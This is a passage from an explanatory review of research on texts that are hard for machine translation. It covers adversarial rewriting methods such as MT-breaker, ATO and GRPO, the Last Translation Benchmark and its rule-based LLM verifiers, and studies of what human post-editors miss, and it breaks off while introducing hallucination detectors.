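People's sense of what is hard may also be a poor guide to where machine translation fails. A human translator's scores across texts correlated only weakly with those of four machine systems, with τ between 0.11 and 0.14. Between pairs of machine systems, τ ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. The LLM judges may have done badly partly because their instructions asked how skilled a translator would have to be.

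### Hard texts at WMT25 and WMT26

Kocmi and colleagues describe how the organisers of the 2025 competition used a newer version of Sentinel-src to choose test documents. The organisers scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They read the selected texts and removed garbled ones. For the speech domain, they started with about 2,700 online videos per language, discarded 90 percent of the documents at the selection stage and removed about two thirds of the rest by hand.

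Speech was the hardest domain to translate and literary text the easiest. Varied vocabulary can't explain this, because the English speech transcripts had only 24 different words per 100 words of text, compared with 30 in the literary texts and 41 in the news. Kocmi and colleagues think errors in the automatic transcripts were probably the cause. The comparison is also uneven, because the organisers selected speech, news and social media posts for difficulty but had too little literary text to do the same. The English literary text was two chapters of a single amateur story, so the result does not show that fiction is generally easy to translate.

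WMT25 also included test suites, sets of texts aimed at particular problems. Six of them showed that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, linguistic complexity and specialised terms, and with gender in some language pairs. The organisers of WMT26 (2026) planned to test whether systems could reproduce a writer's informal style on request, including stretched words such as "yuhuuuuuu".

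The WMT26 test set seems harder to translate than WMT24. In *North Small Translate* (September 2026), Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues had people mark errors in one strong system's translations of texts from both sets into nine languages with plenty of data. The share of segments with at least one major error rose from 15.8 percent on WMT24 to 24.0 percent on WMT26. The increase was largest for Mexican Spanish, from 14.2 to 34.9 percent, but the share fell for Korean, from 29.9 to 19.3 percent.

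The paper calls WMT24 "nearly solved" for these languages. That is generous for a test on which about one segment in six has a major error, although the same company's newest system is better than the one in the comparison. The two evaluations were done in different months with partly different annotators. The comparison also does not adjust for segment length, and longer segments have more chances to contain a major error. The lead author works for the AI company Cohere and is an organiser of the competition.

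### Rewriting a text until a system fails

Most ordinary text is now too easy to test the best systems well. After only its first stage of additional training, Cohere's model translated more than 90 percent of the company's training documents without a major error. Researchers have therefore started constructing hard texts.

Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, began by asking seven machine translation specialists to find weaknesses in a system while thinking aloud. Several started with idioms, and one with song lyrics. When they found a small error, most kept changing the same text to provoke a larger one. The researchers automated this approach in a method called MT-breaker:

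1. A translation system translates a starting text, called a seed.
2. An LLM receives the text and its translation, and rewrites the text to make it harder.
3. The system translates the new version, and the LLM tries again with the full history in view.
4. After about ten rounds, quality-estimation software picks the version with the worst translation.

In one case, "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" The team also ran MT-breaker without seeds. For comparison, they had an LLM write hard texts from scratch, without feedback from the translation system, and kept the hardest of every ten. All the figures below run from 0 to 100, and an LLM rated the texts.

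| Measure | Original texts | From scratch, no feedback | MT-breaker with seeds | MT-breaker without seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality, rated by an LLM | 89.8 | 73.9 | 67.5 | 45.4 |
| Translation quality, rated by MetricX | 87.3 | 72.9 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| Word rarity | 17.7 | 46.1 | 35.7 | 54.8 |
| Syntactic complexity | 40.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 70.4 |
| Naturalness | 92.9 | 54.2 | 82.7 | 29.8 |

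The hardest texts had the rarest words and the most complex syntax, which seems to support the common assumption that these features predict translation failure. However, an LLM told to write difficult text might add rare words and long constructions whether or not they cause errors. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that LLMs imitate what people online call difficult for human translators. The texts written without feedback had rarer words and more complex syntax than the seeded MT-breaker texts, but which set was harder depends on which of the two quality scores is used.

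The rewritten texts were hardest for the system that MT-breaker had targeted. Seeded texts aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered that model's average quality score from 89 to 77, while those aimed at each of the other systems lowered Gemini's score to between 81 and 82. Much of the difficulty therefore carries over to other systems, but a test set built against one system would put that system at an unfair disadvantage in a ranking.

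### Swapping words to raise predicted difficulty

Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO) uses no LLM instructions. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, had a program search directly for word swaps that make Sentinel-src predict a worse translation. The program tries to minimise this quantity:

loss = D + 20 × (−log P(acceptable)) + 50 × (1 − similarity)

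D is Sentinel-src's prediction, and a lower value means the text is harder to translate. P(acceptable) is a second network's estimate of the probability that the text is grammatical. The last term keeps the versions under consideration from becoming too different from one another.

Suppose a swap lowers D from 0.30 to 0.10 but also lowers P(acceptable) from 0.95 to 0.90. The gain in difficulty reduces the loss by 0.20, but the grammar term raises it by about 1.08, so the swap increases the loss overall.

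One round of the search works like this:

1. The program starts with about 50 versions of a text. For each one, it calculates gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if any token were replaced with any other.
2. It shortlists the 200 most promising swaps, leaving out punctuation and any position it changed in the last two rounds.
3. It tries 64 swaps on each version, which gives about 3,200 new versions.
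4. It calculates the actual loss for all of them.
5. It keeps the best versions and adds 15 random ones, so that the search does not get stuck on near-copies.

ATO-Direct, the simpler variant, swaps only whole words and then chooses the version with the lowest perplexity. ATO-TwoPhase can also insert fragments of words, which often produces nonsense. It then runs a second search that only lowers perplexity. One text began as "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned it into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase ended with "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

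The predicted difficulty of this text rose from 53 to 71 percent, although the final sentence looks easy to translate, with common words and simple syntax. A prediction alone does not show that a text is hard, so the researchers had three systems translate 200 texts into five languages. They scored the translations with xCOMET, and people rated a sample of 25 texts on scales from 1 to 5.

| Version of the text | Perplexity | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation quality, rated by people |
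|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 62.4 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by an LLM | 119.4 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase lowered xCOMET scores more than any other method in the table, and the drop was similar for the oldest system, NLLB (0.13), and Gemini 3 Flash (0.11). But human ratings of translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. The source texts became much worse. On the grammar scale, 2 means major problems and 3 means noticeable ones.

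In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, replacing two words in each text with random ones lowered xCOMET scores even more than ATO did. Averaged over the same systems and languages, the score fell to about 0.75 when the new words were common and 0.78 when they were rarer. On MetricX, the rarer words did slightly more damage. Common and rarer words were therefore about equally harmful, which suggests that the damage came from words that did not fit rather than from their rarity. Even the rarer words occur at least once in about three million words, so the experiment provides little evidence about words like "hirple".

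### Perplexity and difficulty

Kalikman and colleagues report that ATO-TwoPhase made texts harder to translate while slightly lowering their perplexity, which would mean the texts became harder without becoming less familiar. The evidence for a fall in perplexity is very weak, because the averages were 69.3 before and 68.5 after, with margins of error of about 43 and 12. The second phase also searched for texts with low perplexity under Qwen 2.5, the same model the researchers used to measure the result. Such a search can find texts that are likely under the model but seem unlikely to people, and the grammar ratings suggest that this one did.

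The results are still evidence against using perplexity to measure difficulty. ATO-TwoPhase had a lower xCOMET score than ATO-Direct, even though it left perplexity almost unchanged and ATO-Direct more than tripled it.

Perplexity is probably only loosely connected to translation failure, because it averages over a whole text and one strange word has a limited effect. If one token in a 20-token sentence becomes 1,000 times less probable and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(1/20), or about 1.4. An increase from 50 to 70, for example, would be easy to miss even if that word ruined the translation.

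Perplexity is also measured on text in only one language, while translation difficulty depends on how the two languages correspond. An English model can easily predict "bucket" after "kick the", so the idiom may have low perplexity, but a system may still translate it literally and get it wrong. A string of unusual product codes has high perplexity, but a system only has to copy it.

### Training a model to write hard text

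In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to make English texts harder to translate, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote several rewrites of each text, a program scored them, and training made the rewrites with above-average scores more probable.

The main part of the reward for turning a text x into a rewrite y was

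difficulty reward = 5 × (Q(x) − Q(y)), limited to between −2 and 2

where Q is an estimate of translation quality. A rewrite that lowers Q from 0.70 to 0.50 earns 1.0. Other parts of the reward favoured correct grammar, a similar meaning and a similar length.

The team trained one version of the model with Sentinel-src as Q. For another version, Q was the average CometKiwi score of Italian translations of the text by two systems, NLLB and Helsinki. The table gives results on WMT25 texts. An LLM rated word rarity and syntactic complexity from 0 to 100.

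| Version of the text | CometKiwi | Sentinel-src | Word rarity | Syntactic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | −1.56 | 38 | 61 |
| Rewritten by the untrained model | 0.64 | −1.62 | 45 | 81 |
| Rewritten after training on Sentinel-src | 0.66 | −2.01 | 51 | 84 |
| Rewritten after training on CometKiwi | 0.48 | −1.95 | 44 | 70 |

Some of the clearest evidence against the assumption that rare words and complex syntax make texts hard to translate comes from comparing versions of a model that rewrites texts. The version trained on Sentinel-src used the rarest words and the most complex syntax, but its texts were no harder to translate than the originals. The version trained on CometKiwi made texts much harder with more moderate changes, and its words were shorter on average than those in the originals. It favoured slangy, idiomatic phrases such as "low key", "real deal" and "dead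 set". One rewrite replaced "rebranded herself" with "gone all high-end hip".

Sentinel-src was the best practical predictor for human-written texts, but a model trained to lower its score produced texts that it wrongly rated as difficult. CometKiwi is biased towards literal translations of idioms, so it might give a bad score to a good translation of a slangy rewrite.

Ten native German speakers rated NLLB's German translations of 50 texts and their rewrites on a scale from 1 to 100. The translations averaged 56.5 for the original texts, 57.6 for the untrained model's rewrites, and 41.3 for the rewrites by the model trained on CometKiwi. So the trained model's rewrites really were harder to translate, at least for NLLB, even into a language that the training had not used.

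Training for longer made the scores even worse, but it also ruined the texts. By step 3,500, the model was repeating a few phrases, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times. The researchers therefore evaluated the checkpoint from step 2,000.

### Whether unnatural texts are a fair test

People rarely write sentences like the ones these methods produce, and some of the sentences have no correct translation. In one ATO text, certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. NLLB translated this into German as the methods not being helpful to them. Kalikman and colleagues count this as an error, but no translator could know what the English means. Professional annotators also marked some MT-breaker texts as untranslatable, mostly those that did not start from a seed.

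Zouhar and colleagues accept that their texts are unlike what users normally submit, but say this is intentional because rare and difficult texts show how badly a system can fail. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to find faults, but error rates on such texts don't measure how often users will encounter those faults. When people write sentences to be hard, as in the Last Translation Benchmark, the writer of each sentence at least knows what it means.

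The objection is strongest for ATO, where the texts' grammar declined far more than the quality of their translations. It is weaker for the reinforcement-learning method, which lowered translation quality by 15 points, the texts' naturalness ratings by 7 and their grammar ratings by 3. The least natural rewrites did not clearly have the worst translations, although 50 texts are too few to rule out a connection. In both 2026 studies, people rated only translations by NLLB, a 2022 model, so their ratings do not show how well current LLMs would translate such texts.

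## The Last Translation Benchmark and the sentences that defeat current systems

The Last Translation Benchmark relies on people rather than automatic searches to find hard texts. Contributors wrote or chose every text and supplied a correct translation. Zouhar and colleagues released the first version in September 2026, with 3,456 examples in 109 languages from 307 contributors. Most examples are short (about 20 words on average), and 5 percent include an image, audio or video. The task is to translate into English in 73 percent of the examples and from English in 14 percent. The rest do not involve English.

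### How an example gets in

1. A contributor chooses two languages, enters a text and writes a correct translation.
2. Up to ten systems translate the text. They include Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. The contributor looks for errors in the output and writes verification rules, which are pass-or-fail conditions for a correct translation. Examples have 1.8 rules on average.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks each translation against each rule. The contributor can submit the example only if the human translation passes every rule and no more than two of the systems do.
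5. Another contributor who knows both languages checks that the error matters and that an expert translator could have avoided it.

The last check excludes texts that nobody could translate with confidence. "We looked for a match" fails because a translator cannot tell whether "match" means a matchstick or a game. It would pass with enough context to settle the meaning, as in "We wanted to start a fire so we looked for a match."

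Contributors made about ten translation attempts for each valid example. Some were probably revisions of the same text, but even people looking for failures apparently did not find them immediately.

### What the rules tell a judge

An LLM that judges translations usually gets the source, the translation and a description of the scoring scale. It has to find any error without help, and it may miss one for the same reason that the translating model made it. If a model fails to infer that the two nurses who share a men's record are men, it will not mark a feminine noun in the Czech translation as an error.

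A verification rule gives the judge information that the translator did not have. In one English example, researchers are invited to submit a "paper" to a workshop. Most systems translated the word into German as "Papier", which means the material. The rule requires "Artikel" or "Paper" and forbids "Papier". A judge can apply that rule even if it would have chosen "Papier" itself. Zouhar and colleagues call an LLM that applies such rules a "verifier".

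But a rule covers only the problem its writer had in mind, so a translation can pass with a different mistake in it, or fail because of one word when the rest is good.

### Results for 29 systems

For the main comparison, Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text-only examples that were especially difficult, produced varied output and covered a balanced set of language pairs. They used six LLMs both as verifiers with the rules and as general judges without them. The table shows eight of the translators. All scores run from 0 to 100.

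| Translator | Examples that passed all rules, lowest to highest verifier | Average score from general judges | Score from people, without / with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 90–100% | 77 | 81 / 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 84 | 77 / 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | 85 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22% | 78 | 61 / 51 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18% | 81 | 64 / 52 |
| Gemma 4 | 7–12% | 76 | 58 / 45 |
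| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3–10% | 76 | 53 / 40 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 60 | 39 / 28 |

The general judges' instructions describe a score of 65 to 80 as "good", meaning the translation needs only light proofreading. Every LLM in the table scored at least 76, even GPT-5.4 Mini, which failed on at least nine examples in ten. All six judges also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations higher than the human ones.

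The human translations had an unfair advantage with the verifiers because the same contributor wrote each translation and its rules. The researchers therefore asked 22 people to score translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. The human translations came first both times, but their lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 23 once the raters had the rules. The rules may have revealed errors the raters had overlooked, and may also have persuaded them to take a small problem as seriously as the contributor did.

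People ranked the seven translators they scored in the same order with and without the rules. Each of the six verifiers agreed with that order on 20 of the 21 pairs, differing only on Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. General judges agreed with people less, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.35, compared with 0.90 for the verifiers. The difference is large, although the comparison covers only seven translators.

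Rules also reduced Gemma 4's bias toward its own translations. As a general judge, it ranked them higher than other LLMs did by 28 percent of the ranking's length, compared with 9 percent as a verifier.

The 29 systems do not include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, scores these three models at 87 to 89 out of 100 on the WMT26 test set, based on two LLM judges that had reference translations. Those scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on the Last Translation Benchmark, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85 from general judges on texts where it failed about two thirds of the time.

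### Why the pass rates are so low

The acceptance rule keeps scores low. If no more than two of ten systems may pass on a text, their average pass rate cannot exceed 20 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the ten systems that contributors tested against averaged 11 percent on the 911 examples. That average mostly reflects how contributors and researchers selected the examples.

The results for the other 19 systems are more informative, because no contributor could pick examples that defeated them. Even the best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 15 to 23 percent of the examples, so the difficulty is not specific to the systems on the platform. The differences between systems are also informative, since the acceptance rule does not determine which two may pass. But comparing a platform system with one of the other 19 is slightly unfair to the platform system.

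Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say that it does not estimate typical quality. According to *Hy-MT3*, when one model from Tencent's previous generation, Hy-MT2, translated 5,000 texts from real use, 44 percent of the translations had no accuracy problems. But a Hy-MT2 model passed only 2 to 7 percent of the examples in the Last Translation Benchmark, even though the rules check for just one or two problems in each.

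The benchmark will probably stay difficult because the organisers plan to keep accepting examples and to update the systems on the platform. Contributors to later versions will therefore have to find texts that defeat newer models. A low score on a later version would not mean that translation had stopped improving. To measure progress, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same version.

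### What the difficult texts have in common

To describe the sources of difficulty, two linguists independently labelled some of the examples and developed a set of categories from them. An LLM then labelled the whole collection. An example can have several labels, and the average is 2.3. Below are some of the largest categories, and then all four kinds of "atypical" language.

| Source of difficulty | Examples | Illustration |
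|---|---|---|
| Metaphor, including idioms | 1,082 | A Catalan speaker calls a new colleague "a melon to be opened", meaning an unknown quantity |
| Cultural artefact | 986 | A Korean shopkeeper politely calls an elderly customer "grandma" |
| Polysemy (a word with several meanings) | 946 | An academic "paper" |
| Features of one variety of a language | 699 | Classical Telugu |
| Social and other conventions | 480 | Units of measurement |
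| Slang | 453 | "Tu as tout whippin" for "You're mixing everything up" in French |
| Atypical: garden-path sentence | 128 | "He has 2 electrons. Xe has 54 electrons." |
| Atypical: deliberate confusion | 118 | A request to translate a sentence written without vowels and keep it that way |
| Atypical: word used as an unusual part of speech | 70 | A Catalan participle used as a noun |
| Atypical: rare word | 2 | – |

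Metaphors account for 31 percent of the examples, while all the atypical labels together account for at most 9 percent. A separate set of labels classifies examples by the level of language at which the problem occurs, with 3,122 under word meaning, 1,385 under meaning in context and 393 under syntax. Most of the texts are therefore difficult because of what their words mean in a particular setting, and few have a complicated structure.

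The counts do not show how often each kind of text causes a failure, because nobody recorded how many texts of each kind contributors tried. Suppose contributors tried 2,000 metaphors and 100 garden-path sentences, and the systems failed on 50% of the metaphors and 90% of the garden-path sentences. The benchmark would contain 1,000 metaphors and only 90 garden-path sentences, even though garden-path sentences were much more likely to cause a failure.

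Contributors probably tried many idioms. When the developers of MT-breaker asked translation specialists to find a system's weaknesses, several started with idioms. Contributors could also become co-authors after ten accepted examples, which rewarded anyone who found a kind of text that worked and kept using it. Zouhar and colleagues say the game-like setting encouraged some contributors to submit strange constructions, so it may have raised the atypical counts as well.

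There is some independent evidence that idioms are a real weakness. Kocmi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found through human evaluation that an early version of their 2026 translation model had trouble with idioms, tone and formality. In response, they built a training set of 512,000 translated sentences for idioms.

The count of two rare words is misleading because slang, dialect words, archaic words and new internet terms are often rare but have their own labels. For example, the taxonomy classes "Frnk", a Czech sound word that one system turned into "Frank", as onomatopoeia. "Rare word" seems to be for words with no more specific label. A better test of the role of rarity would compare how often the difficult words and the correctly translated words occur in a large collection of text.

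The accuracy of the labels also depends on the LLM that assigned them. The paper does not report how well the LLM's labels agree with the linguists'. A model that does not recognise a slang term or a pun may misclassify the example for the same reason it would mistranslate it.

### Four examples

One task was to translate a passage of classical Telugu verse, from southern India, into the modern language. In the passage, some men are afraid to go near a bow. Others dare to try to lift it but are too weak and run away through the lanes. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's version, the first group went up to the bow and lost, and the second group fought. GPT-5.4 Mini produced unrelated text about a forest and mountains.

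All the systems garbled this passage. Zouhar and colleagues mainly blame a letter, ఱ, that is rare in modern Telugu, but the verse also has contracted words and a word order shaped by rhyme. Translating the verse again with only that letter modernised would show how much it matters. Of the four examples, this one is most like the film subtitles that medical translation systems failed to translate, because its spelling, vocabulary and structure are all unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 Mini failed in a similar way, producing text unrelated to the source. The human translation has a small error too, as it has the men cross the lanes instead of darting into them. It still passed because the rule covers only the phrase about being afraid.

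In Hausa, a West African language, "Wannan daminar ruwa ake yi marka-marka" means that the rain is torrential this rainy season. Google Translate translated it as "This monsoon is marked." GPT-5.4 Mini wrote that the rain "falls in patches", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about a "type of water" that "is done occasionally".

Google Translate seems to have connected "marka" with the English word "mark". Claude's sentence is odd enough to make a reader suspicious. GPT-5.4 Mini's sentence is the most dangerous of the three because it sounds like a normal remark about the weather but changes heavy rain to patchy rain. The model got the subject and grammar right but not the expression that carries the point. "Marka-marka" is probably rare in most training text, although the paper discusses it as a matter of intensity and as a false friend, a word that resembles an unrelated word in another language.

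The Japanese word インプレゾンビ combines "impression", meaning a view of a social media post, with "zombie", and refers to spam accounts that post or reply to attract views. The writer of the example was put off by notifications full of them. Most systems translated the term literally into Spanish as "zombis de impresiones", without explaining it. The contributor's translation describes spam accounts that try to accumulate impressions.

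This failure is less clear-cut than the Hausa one. The systems translated both parts of the word correctly, and some Spanish speakers who use social media might guess what it means. The rule requires an explanation, much as the translators spell out "NSW" as "New South Wales". A model that translated the term literally, keeping the image, may still have been able to explain what it means.

**"He has 2 electrons. Xe has 54 electrons."** is a garden-path example, which leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation. "He" and "Xe" are the chemical symbols for helium and xenon, but "He" looks like a pronoun, and "Xe" can too, because some people use it as a gender-neutral pronoun. A correct German translation would keep both symbols ("He hat 2 Elektronen. Xe hat 54 Elektronen."). A system that translated "He" as a pronoun would write "Er hat 2 Elektronen."

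Zouhar and colleagues mention this example without giving any system's output, so the German error is only an illustration. The words are common and the syntax is simple. The text is hard because "He" at the start of an English sentence is almost always a pronoun, while the evidence against that reading comes later and takes some knowledge of chemistry to recognize. The same imbalance between a common reading and an unusual one can lead a system to wrongly translate the headmaster as the person who gives the detention.

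In all four examples, much of the difficulty is in understanding the source, so they might remain difficult in other target languages. To test this, the researchers had an LLM adapt 100 examples to Czech, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Hebrew. Of the adapted examples, 48 percent still met the acceptance rule, and human reviewers approved 64 percent of those, or a little under a third of the total. Most garden-path sentences, cultural references and wordplay transferred. Examples that depended on the original target language often did not, because a rule about grammatical gender, for instance, has no use in Chinese or Persian.

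### What happens when models get the rules

A model may fail because it does not notice the problem or because it could not solve the problem even if it did. To find out which, Zouhar and colleagues had LLMs translate the examples with no hints, with rules the LLMs had written beforehand, and with the contributors' rules. ChrF in the table measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the human one.

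| Hints in the prompt | Passed all rules | Score from general judges | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 68.6 | 50.1 |
| Rules written by the LLM | 13.0% | 69.6 | 49.2 |
| Rules written by people | 89.8% | 85.9 | 64.2 |

Part of the rise to 89.8 percent is expected because the models received the conditions that the verifier would then check. But the translations also improved on measures that did not use the rules. The general judges gave them higher scores, and they became more similar to the human translations. MetricX scores computed without a reference translation did not reflect the improvement, falling slightly from 81.7 without hints to 79.7 with them.

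Many of the rules give away the answer, so the experiment does not show that models could translate nine tenths of these texts just by being more careful. One rule requires "babka" to mean "pastry" in its context. A model that follows it no longer has to work out the meaning. The rule for "marka-marka" requires the translation to convey heavy or continuous rain, so a model could pass without ever having learned the expression.

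Other rules mostly state something the model could have inferred. The source implies that the nurses are men, and leading models can very probably refer to male nurses in Czech. A model could likewise infer from the "formaggio" question that the word should stay in Italian. If the rule fixes such an example, the model probably had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it.

A third kind of rule, such as one requiring a creative pun, identifies the task but leaves most of the work to the model. Success with these rules is better evidence of ability, because the model still has to invent the pun. The paper does not report results separately for each kind of rule, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from noticing the problem and how much from being given the answer.

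Rules that the LLMs wrote themselves produced only a small gain, from 7.3 to 13.0 percent, which shows that asking a model to anticipate problems is not enough. The researchers attribute the gain to what is in effect longer reasoning. During data collection, reviewers usually rejected LLM-written rules because they were too generic or missed the main difficulty. This result also does not separate noticing a difficulty from knowing how to resolve it, because to write a useful rule about "babka", a model has to recognise that the word is a likely source of error and know which meaning is right.

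A more informative experiment would give hints in stages. The prompt could first only mark the difficult word, then identify the kind of problem it poses, and finally give its meaning. If the model translates "marka-marka" as torrential rain once the word is marked, it had already learned the expression. If the translation improves only after the prompt mentions heavy rain, the model probably had not learned the expression, and checking its own draft would not have supplied the meaning.

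## What human post-editors catch and what they miss

On the Last Translation Benchmark, models did far better when a person told them what to watch for. A post-editor usually gets no such help, and a good draft may have only one error every few pages.

### How post-editing works

A typical job goes like this:

1. Software splits the document into segments, usually single sentences, and a translation system drafts a translation of each one.
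2. Quality-estimation software may score the drafts, so that the company can send only the doubtful ones to an editor.
3. The editor sees the source and the draft side by side and decides, segment by segment, whether to change anything.
4. On some jobs, a second person checks the result.
5. The software saves the finished sentence pairs in a translation memory, a database that suggests earlier translations when a similar sentence comes up.

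Light post-editing aims for a text that readers can understand, so the editor can leave awkward phrasing alone. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation, and the international standard ISO 18587, from 2017, sets requirements for it. Both require the editor to correct errors in meaning.

The Swedish news article *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study by the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI. The study covered 119 articles in ten language pairs and 1,068 hours of work, about nine hours per article. Translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publishing it. Three out of four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 percent of the errors changed the meaning of the original.

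These figures cover only the errors the translators noticed. Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's paid translators after finding hallucinations they had missed, including wrong source references. The association's founder, John Zimmerman, writes that other editors flagged well under one percent of its articles. That isn't an error rate either, because it leaves out any errors Wikipedia's editors also missed.

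### Why fluent errors get past a reader

Post-editors can spot garbled text at a glance, but a fluent mistranslation such as "The headmaster gave the pupil detention" reads like a correct translation. To catch it, an editor has to check who does what in the source for every sentence.

Colliander gives two examples from specialist translators. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, found an AI translation in which the symbol μ ("micro") had become "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found "Madame X, épouse Y" (Mrs X, who is married to Y) translated as if X were marrying Y. Bereuter thinks such errors are much harder to find now that AI translations read naturally.

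Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, estimated how often a translation is fluent but wrong. They counted a translation h, with reference translation r, if it met two conditions:

fluency(h) > τ₁ and adequacy(h, r) < τ₂

The fluency score came from a simple language model and measured how well each word followed the ones before it. The adequacy score combined BLEU with a comparison of the words' meanings. To set the threshold τ₂, the researchers paired reference translations with unrelated ones and chose a value that classified 99 percent of these pairs as inadequate.

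In a test of 36 systems that translated TED talks into English from six languages, less than 2 percent of each system's output was fluent but inadequate. NMT systems produced more of this output than SMT systems with similar BLEU scores, and further training on TED talks reduced it. The worst was a Chinese-to-English NMT system that had not been trained on TED talks. It translated a sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".

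The true figures are probably even lower, because the fluency test counted many clumsy sentences as fluent. They are also far below the 35 percent that Müller and colleagues found when medical systems translated other subjects. Martindale and colleagues trained their general systems on millions of film subtitles and, for most languages, on other text too. This training text is much closer to a TED talk than a medicine leaflet is.

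However, the threshold catches only translations that have almost nothing to do with the reference. The sentence about the headmaster contains every word of the correct translation, so it would count as adequate. The 2 percent therefore consists mostly of errors that an editor would catch by glancing at the source and leaves out the ones that take close comparison.

### What professionals miss, with and without highlights

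The best evidence on what professional editors miss comes from an experiment with planted errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) worked with 42 professional translators from English into Italian or Dutch. The NMT model NLLB translated 64 documents, all social media posts or biomedical abstracts, and 24 of the translators edited these drafts. Six others had edited them beforehand to supply data for the experiment, and the remaining 12 judged the results.

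The researchers also tested whether it helps to highlight suspicious words. They divided the 24 editors into four groups, with three editors per language in each:

- **No highlights.** The editors saw only the source and the draft.
- **Earlier edits.** The program highlighted words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. This shows how much nearly ideal software could help.
- **xCOMET.** The largest version of this quality-estimation model highlighted what it took to be errors.
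- **NLLB's uncertainty.** The researchers ran NLLB ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and highlighted words whose probability varied most.

Before editing began, they planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, for example by removing a negation, swapping two numbers or changing an acronym. The table also shows how many major errors professional annotators found in 148 of the segments after editing, averaged over the three editors.

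| | No highlights | Earlier edits | xCOMET | NLLB's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of text changed, Italian | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Share of text changed, Dutch | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Major errors left, Italian (55 in the draft) | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch (39 in the draft) | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

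Without highlights, the professionals missed more than half of the planted errors. None of the six corrected any of the three wrong acronyms in one document, and only one noticed a pair of swapped numbers. Three restored a missing negation. All six dealt with text that had no basis in the source.

Highlights raised the correction rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. The method based on NLLB's uncertainty highlighted every planted error, but the editors still left 40 percent of them in the text. Perhaps they looked at the highlighted words and thought they were fine, or had stopped taking the highlights seriously because so many were false alarms. A third to a half of the editors restored the missing negation, and highlights did not raise that share.

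The planted errors show little sign that editors relied on highlights so much that they overlooked unmarked errors. xCOMET did not mark three of the planted errors in either language. Editors who saw its highlights corrected those three about 36 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for editors without highlights. For the six errors that xCOMET marked in both languages, the rates were 78 and 61 percent. The groups, with six editors each, were too small to rule out over-trust.

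With highlights, the Italian editors changed more than twice as much text as without them, while the Dutch editors changed about a third less. Italian editors who saw highlights based on earlier edits changed 37 percent of the highlighted text. Those who never saw the highlights changed 18 percent of that same text and 6 percent of text chosen at random. So the highlights did mark weak spots, but they also prompted changes that the other editors did not think necessary.

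No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster, and speed depended much more on the individual editor. Sarti and colleagues compared each editor's speed with highlights to their later speed without them. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the editors were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long, but on social media posts two thirds were faster, by up to three times. The researchers suggest that editors check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while a highlighted phrase in a social media post often has a quick stylistic fix.

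The effect of highlighting on quality is unclear. Texts edited with highlights based on earlier edits had the fewest major errors in Italian and the most in Dutch. With only three editors per group, one careless or very careful person could account for much of this difference. Annotators scored the edited texts clearly higher than the drafts in all four groups. However, xCOMET scores did not improve for the biomedical texts, so a company that used xCOMET to check its editors' work might conclude that the editing hadn't helped.

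The groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, but most editors said the highlights had not influenced them or helped them find errors. Several called them "more of an eye distraction" or too inaccurate to rely on, and some ignored them and checked every sentence. All the drafts came from a 2022 NMT model, so it is unclear whether editors would catch a similar share of errors in a newer LLM's output.

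### How software picks out suspicious translations

Highlighting helps someone who is already reading a segment, but a company with millions of segments first has to decide which ones people should read. *HalOmi* (2023), a test set for hallucination detectors, separates internal detectors, which use only information from the translating model, from external ones, which use other software.

The simplest internal detector is the model's own confidence. For a translation of L tokens, it is the average log probability:

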